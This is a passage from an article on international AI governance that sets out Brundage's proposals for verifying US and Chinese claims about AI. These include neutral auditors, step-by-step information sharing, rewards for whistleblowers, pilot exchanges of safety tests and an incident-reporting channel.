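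Brundage proposes several ways to reduce the problem. Neutral auditors could confirm a claim without passing on the evidence. Inspectors already check chemical factories for weapons production without taking the owners' trade secrets. Governments could also share a little information at a time and continue only if the other side did the same. They could pay large rewards to whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose a false claim, for example by revealing a hidden data centre, although a Chinese or American official who did so would be taking a serious risk.

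He also suggests pilot projects, modelled on an American–Soviet experiment in which scientists from both sides tested whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could become a small pilot. Each country might run the other's safety tests on an older model already on sale, which would expose few secrets and show whether their engineers could agree on a result. The incident channel could provide stronger evidence of sincerity, because a government that reported a dangerous failure before its rival noticed would be admitting a weakness, which an insincere government would have good reason to avoid.
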